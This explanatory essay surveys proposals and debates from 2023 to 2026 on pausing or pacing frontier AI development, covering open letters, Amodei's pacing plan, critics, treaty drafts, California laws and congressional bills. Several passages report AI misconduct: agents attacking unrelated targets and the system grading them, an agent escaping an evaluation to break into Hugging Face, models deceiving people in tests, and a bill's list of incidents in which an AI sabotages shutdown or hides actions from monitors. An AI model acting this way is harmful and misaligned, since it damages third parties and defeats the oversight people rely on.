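In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Bengio, Russell and Musk, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

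The proposed remedy named the parties and set a minimum length, but its threshold was vague. OpenAI had kept secret how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival had no good way to tell whether its next model would exceed the threshold.

The critics wanted incompatible things. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that six months was far too short and governments should indefinitely shut down large training runs worldwide. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI's 2009 panel, said that only governments could make every team stop, and that letting them halt a technology they didn't understand would be awful for innovation. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors saw the letter as a distraction from present harms and asked for transparency laws instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the signatories had missed most of the technical nuance about where a pause was needed.

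Within weeks, the institute responded to the complaint of vagueness with a policy paper. *Policymaking in the Pause* recommended mandatory outside audits, controls on access to large amounts of computing power, national AI agencies, and legal liability for harm. The labs did not pause, but audits and liability were both being debated again three years later.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also thought the pause was a mistake. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. He writes that trying to fix their misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

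That is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is weaker against the rest of the letter, because companies and governments did not need more capable models to agree on audits or on how to slow down together in an emergency. Three years later they still had no such agreement.

### From a pause to pacing

In July 2026, employees of the frontier labs launched a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They complained that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to do it together. They do not ask anyone to slow down. Stan (2026) reported the launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the letter now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of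 OpenAI and Meta AI.

The request addresses Ng's practical objection to the 2023 letter, that there was no realistic way to carry out a pause. But it is so mild that it would be hard to tell whether a government had met it, since paying for one conference on verification might be enough. John Schulman, a signatory who is chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

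Amodei went further on 12 September, after two developments changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in one of the hacking incidents of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was slight, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

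He also had a new answer to his own question about the extra time. Current models are now capable enough that researchers can learn from how they misbehave. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps, which could overlap. First, each frontier lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

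Amodei's own figures make the third step hard to omit. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts American models generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs reached a dangerous level of capability two years later than planned, and Chinese labs carried on as before, the Chinese labs would reach that level first by a year or more.

His answer is to slow China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports, including restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, better protection against the theft of models, and rules against distillation, where a company trains its model on a rival's outputs. But these measures make it harder to ask China for help. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which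 called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

### "Go ahead"

The most prominent critic was David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now helps lead the president's council on science and technology. Sacks accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry, but told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that concern was "becoming a panic". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his reply to Amodei and Altman, in which he told them to go ahead and slow down. He argued that their two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need nobody's permission. He told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law. He also told them to stop claiming that METR, the evaluation group Amodei had given as an example of a suitable evaluator, is independent, because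 he said it was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. If the labs insisted on choosing their own regulations, he would conclude that they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Sacks is right that no law stops a single company from slowing down. But he also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, just after calling such an agreement a cartel. Antitrust law might forbid the two leading competitors from agreeing on what not to produce.

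The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) pointed out that the September essay did not mention product liability. The columnist argued that an audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, while liability grows with the harm a product can do. By this argument, Amodei was asking for the kind of regulation that Anthropic could best afford.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised the plan as too weak. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also thought nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

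Amodei (2026) proposed an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after those shares began trading. By then he had changed or added detail to several parts of the plan that critics had attacked.

| Objection in September | Amodei's position in November |
|---|---|
| Labs can slow down without permission (Sacks) | Anthropic has delayed a training run and will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones |
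| Evaluators have no penalties behind them (Karpf) | The law should require evaluators, and the government should be able to block training and releases |
| The plan ignores product liability (Townhall) | Regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it |
| METR is not independent (Sacks) | Government agencies, or organisations they license, should also test models |

The timing does not prove that critics caused these changes, and Amodei may have already planned some of them. But the November version is easier to check and harder to dismiss as self-serving. Anthropic's first offer to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is scathing about the whole plan. The new commitments do not have that condition.

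*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that big labs can absorb fixed costs that companies making small custom models could not afford. The strength of this objection depends on whom the rules would cover. Amodei's principles are for frontier companies, and a startup that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. But VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the rules to those models.

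### How much time would it buy?

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. It used the time to improve security and alignment, and has moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

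The next day Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much this would help. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

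The effect is small because Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep improving their methods and testing them in smaller experiments, so the run presumably starts later but with better methods. Each 17 days of postponement delays the final result by only about one day.

Waiting periods do better in the model because they interrupt the feedback itself. Amodei suggested that Congress make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new AI to help build the next one. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

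| Wait before a new model can help build the next | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, not just major new models. Even under those assumptions, the longer wait gains much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

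Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei is describing how much the delay hurts Anthropic in its race with rivals, and Lifland is describing how little it postpones the danger.

Outsiders also can't check it, because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The blogger still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, since staff may still use a new model for safety research during the wait and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

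Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether to pause AI research. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing it.

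In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if China is the obstacle to a pause, Amodei should say he would welcome an indefinite one that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, he should say so and defend his claim that AI can be built safely, which Mowshowitz thinks he asserts without explaining. The question is useful because Amodei's answer would show whether verification could ever change his mind.

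### Would it be legal for the labs to agree?

If labs agree to slow down together, their customers get new products later, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements between competitors. Amodei therefore wanted the government to mediate discussions between the labs, or at least allow them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

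On 18 September 2026, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit is also a criticism of pacing, since the subscribers say they are paying for progress that the companies have conspired to withhold.

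The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell the labs which discussions are safe, such as comparing test results or warning each other about an attack. Guidance would help less with an agreement on how fast to advance, the part of the plan that would slow development. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every lab would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than coordinating with each other. This is a stronger argument for Amodei's legislation than any in his appeal for voluntary coordination.

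### Evaluators and a standards body

Pacing also requires someone to check that labs are doing what they promise. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes an August 2026 podcast in which Sacks said that Amodei also supported the plan, and that the body would report to the government, test models before release and approve them.

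Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices notorious for their queues. He thought the "self-regulatory" label disguised a new government agency, and that models would have to wait for approval while China pulled ahead. He noted that the agencies that approve aircraft and medicines can take years.

His comparison identifies a real drawback, but some supporters see delaying a dangerous release as the purpose of testing. The queue would do harm if harmless models waited as long as dangerous ones, so the design would need a quick way to tell them apart. Amodei worries instead that political institutions move too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

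Mowshowitz doubts that the tests would achieve much even if they were quick. The major labs already test their models and use outside testers, he writes, but failing a test has no consequence. He has the same worry about the risk assessments that Amodei wants to make compulsory. A company that reports in good faith will reveal embarrassing and alarming things, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but one that wants to game the report probably can.

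Evaluators inside a lab can watch how a model is trained and whether staff follow the company's published procedures, which they can't see from the finished model alone. Anthropic committed to allowing such access in September, OpenAI followed, and METR began work at Anthropic in October. Mowshowitz thinks the labs have only partly kept the promise. They have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee can see, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

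METR's first results are evidence for both sides. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, with help from AI, and that the company's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to publish that, so the finding counts against Sacks's charge. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so the public has little of the material needed to check METR's conclusion.

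Lifland supports evaluators, audits and the power to block a model, but he expects disputes over every blocking decision, because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well. He would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. A regulator can count chips without deciding whether a system is dangerous. But a cap holds back careful research as well as careless research.

### Banning superintelligence

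In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

The institute dropped the arbitrary six-month limit it had proposed in 2023, and the signatories of its new statement objected to only one kind of system, leaving present uses of AI alone. But they proposed no way to enforce a ban. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained that nobody could turn the statement into policy. He asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. He argued that if some approved institution had to build it first,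 the ban would create a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world.

The statement also defines superintelligence in a way that would be hard to enforce, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Regulators could not be sure a system met this definition until someone had built it, so a workable ban would have to stop developers earlier, at a threshold inspectors can measure.

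On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, rather than banning it. They wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding. Their proposal runs into the same difficulty, because a regulator would still need some way to measure how far a machine's capabilities exceed those of the people overseeing it.

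#### A draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The group, led by Aaron Scher, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model, to avoid having to define a dangerous AI.

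| Amount of computing | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed, with monitoring |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Owner must declare it and accept monitoring |

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the limit of 10²⁴ is roughly one-twentieth of that. The rule on clusters helps enforce this limit. An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit. Someone could hide a cluster that small, but could not use it to break the limit quickly.

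The limit would weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If they needed only a third as much each year for the same result, then after three years a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 27 times as many, more than GPT-4 needed. The treaty therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

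Research into better training methods is much harder to police than data centres. Inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but a better training method may start as a few pages of mathematics. To enforce a ban on such research, Scher and his colleagues would rely on several overlapping measures, including protection for whistle-blowers. Critics worry about the surveillance of scientists that a ban would require, and about how a government would distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

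The draft says the treaty would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concedes that later advances could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. Much of the text concerns verification because the draft expects little trust between the parties. Lifland names the draft as one of two international deals he would like the United States to pursue.

The treaty is the easiest of these proposals to criticise precisely, because a reader can dispute a particular number or article. It would also require giving up the most. By the end of 2026, many models in everyday use had taken far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit would stop companies from building successors of the same size, including those nobody considers dangerous.

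### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to deter an AI race without requiring rivals to trust each other. They argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. A threatened state could steal information about the project, then corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to race.

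They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that something like it already exists and that governments should make it more stable. States would tell each other which kinds of sabotage to expect at each stage and would build data centres far from cities. The strategy also includes keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and making more chips at home.

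RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied the same month that the nuclear comparison is misleading. Mutual assured destruction discourages attack because whoever strikes first will suffer retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a willingness to strike first, against a rival that may have nuclear weapons. A government that expected such a strike might hide its data centres or spread them out rather than give up the project.

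Others doubted that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack without cause. Satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is computing. A decisive improvement might also come from better methods rather than a larger building.

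Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence has often worked without perfect information or exact red lines, and that spies can learn a lot about labs with poor security. They also defined the danger sign more specifically, focusing on attempts to hand AI research over to AI. That narrows the question of when to act, but as of late 2026 the leading labs already use AI for a growing share of their research, so a state would have to decide how much automation justified an attack.

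As the reply suggests, powerful states probably would try to sabotage a project that threatened them. But that does not make the threat of sabotage a reliable safeguard, and one mistaken attack could start the kind of war the threat is supposed to prevent.

### How far do experts agree about quality?

Experts ought to find it easier to agree about proposals for technical research than about treaties, because research proposals are narrower. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models can judge such proposals. They gave the models 92 pairs of safety research proposals for which experts had already chosen the better of each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree with them 77% of the time.

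Guessing would match the labels 50% of the time, so 77% is a little more than halfway from guesswork to complete agreement. In 92 pairs, a human judge would differ from the label about 21 times. Individual judges may still be reliable. If each pair has a better proposal, and two people independently identify it 87% of the time, they will agree on about 77% of pairs. But agreeing with the labels doesn't show that a judge is right, because the labels record what experts thought of the proposals, and nobody yet knows which proposals would have made a superintelligence safer.

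Experts agree to some extent on what good safety research looks like. They probably agree less about pauses and treaties, which also require them to judge what China would do and how much of AI's benefit to give up. Even so, Lifland and Mowshowitz, who both think Amodei's plan falls well short, agree with him that evaluators belong inside the labs. They disagree with him about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely.

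Some labs hope that AI will soon speed up this research, which would require AI to tell promising proposals from poor ones. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored close to chance and the third scored below chance.

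## Have governments debated the risks, and what came of it?

Most of the remedies experts have proposed would need a government to enforce them. Governments deliberate in three stages. First, politicians raise a danger, for instance by questioning a witness about it. Then they debate specific rules, including whom to cover and how heavily to punish violations. Finally, they pass or reject a law, or sign an agreement. California has been through all three stages twice.

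### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to address "critical harms" such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its final version covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about five times as many operations as GPT-4 needed.

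Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

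Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill and thought it asked for very little. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee. She also thought it would discourage them from publishing models for anyone to download, because nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Andrew Ng wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself. OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic objected to punishing developers before any harm had occurred.

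Legislators changed the bill in response. They dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it. They limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting another company's model. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed the bill.

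Both houses passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but thought a law based on a model's size would give the public a "false sense of security", since a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The second objection supports a narrower law, but the first supports a wider one that also covers small models, and that would burden the startups many opponents wanted to protect.

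Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group on what to do instead. The group recommended more transparency, protection for whistle-blowers and incident reporting. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on the group's draft report that a fixed threshold can go out of date, covering large models that prove harmless and missing smaller ones that are dangerous. Wiener used the group's work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

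| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with a yearly review of the definition |
| Protection for small companies | Training must cost over $100 million | Strictest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Developer must write and follow one | Developer must publish and follow one |
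| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Not required |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 addressed the complaints about liability, downloadable models and small companies. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold, so it did little about Newsom's main objection. It became law mostly because Wiener dropped the provisions that could have stopped a release, and each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The debate was still serious, because critics attacked particular clauses, legislators rewrote them, and one of the best-known critics helped shape the replacement. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier safety laws.

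### Congress moves from questions to bills

In June 2025 a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Representative Jill Tokuda, quoted in Transformer, asked a witness whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's loss of control could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Nathaniel Moran asked about AI automating AI research. Seth Moulton suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had scared many members of the committee.

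That same week the Senate was considering a provision to block state AI laws for ten years. Senators removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. President Trump returned to the idea in December with an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order could not stop states from legislating.

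Meanwhile, some members of Congress had begun drafting rules. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Congress Docket, the programme would help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and loss of human oversight, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Three bills of 2026 show how far members disagree about the right remedy.

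| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 9925 | H.R. 9917 | H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 |
| Covers | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| Main requirement | Publish safety plans and accept audits | Be able to shut the system down | Stop advanced development until a new department sets rules, and never build superintelligence |
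| Heaviest penalty | $10 million a day, and prosecution if wilful | $20 million a day | 20 years in prison |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | In committee | In committee in both houses |

#### The Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill in July 2026. Its duties grow with a company's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Every frontier developer must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and have more than $50 million in revenue, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must let a licensed "independent verification organisation" see their unredacted records at any time.

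The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and lists loss of control among the causes.

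The verifiers must judge whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Jones tried to make the same comparison for AI as a whole, using probabilities he had made up. A verifier would know much more about one particular model, but would still have no agreed way to measure the chance of a catastrophe. And a useful enough model could pass even if it were still quite dangerous.

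The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a more practical criticism. The bill relies heavily on a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write the main rules, but it creates that office in a single line among the definitions.

The fiercest dispute is over whether the federal law should override state laws, which is called pre-emption. The bill began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) records that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI, including a California law on disclosing training data. The July bill blocks only new state duties on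 frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, but these are the subjects of SB 53.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that under the new version, federal law would override only weaker state laws, and developers would have to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. The changes address the critics' objections, but the bill may lose its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who has not agreed to them.

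#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to be able to stop an AI system from running, cut off its users or shut it down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or unintentionally killing at least ten people.

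After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill has some gaps. A company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The bill also would not cover a lab with a dangerous system but no paying customers, because coverage depends on revenue.

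A third gap is that the draft excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so it may not cover the most famous incident of the year. On 16 July, three days after the date on the published draft, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was OpenAI's and had escaped from an evaluation, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. OpenAI could argue that the break-in was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agent got out, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the draft.

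#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their bill three weeks before the bill itself. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* gives the bill's final definition as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The change matters because many people would say that existing models already match humans at a broad range of tasks.

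The pause would affect models far less capable than superintelligence. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune systems above the threshold, or release any they had not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

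The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. This ban would let regulators act early. But current models have already deceived people in tests, so someone would have to decide how much deception makes a model illegal.

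The bill partly answers the best-known objection, that China would carry on, by directing the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. ITIF (2026), the think tank that raised this objection, also argued that AI's benefits are already tangible while its worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. Sanders replied to this kind of argument by pointing to the industry's own warnings. He said that if its leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them go further.

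The length of the pause may be a bigger practical problem. A president who disliked AI could prolong it for years by leaving posts in the new department empty, while one who disliked the ban could appoint people who would write weak rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a verifiable deal with China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

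### The case against acting now

Trump mainly argues that AI is a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the United Nations in September 2026, adding that America was far ahead of China and would stay there. He has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control it. House Speaker Mike Johnson warns in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* that rushing into an emergency session would lose the race, and says Congress should treat AI as it has treated earlier technologies.

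The argument about China is strong against a law that would stop American companies while Chinese ones continued. It is much weaker against the Frontier Act's audits or the Kill Switch Act's shutdown controls, which need not delay companies for long. Trump also assumes that the winner would control what it had built. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the country that builds one first could lose control of it. His administration has not always put the race first, either. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped.

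Johnson had a good point about haste. The House had only four working days left before the election campaign, and a law about an unfamiliar technology written in that time could easily do harm. But haste does not explain why Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were still revising an AI safety bill in September 2026, three years after they introduced it.

Others questioned the motives of the people raising the alarm. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz shared posts suggesting that Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, might be coordinating with nonprofits that give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was personal. But Cruz also called the subject "scary stuff" and hoped to make progress with Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks.

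The administration has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order in June invited developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left room for later regulation. A large developer that refused an audit would risk only embarrassment under the accord, but could have to pay up to $1 million a day under the Frontier Act, which also relies on auditors.

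#### What the midterms may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They will control committees from January, so they can hold hearings, demand documents and bring bills to a vote. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the party has. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

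Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Obernolte had hoped to put a combined package to a vote in December, but the AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain.

More members of Congress now have a reason to work on AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists plans from several members, including Wiener, who won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards and fines. A new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which Moran co-chairs with two Democrats, has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write bills. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work.

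### Debates in Britain and Europe

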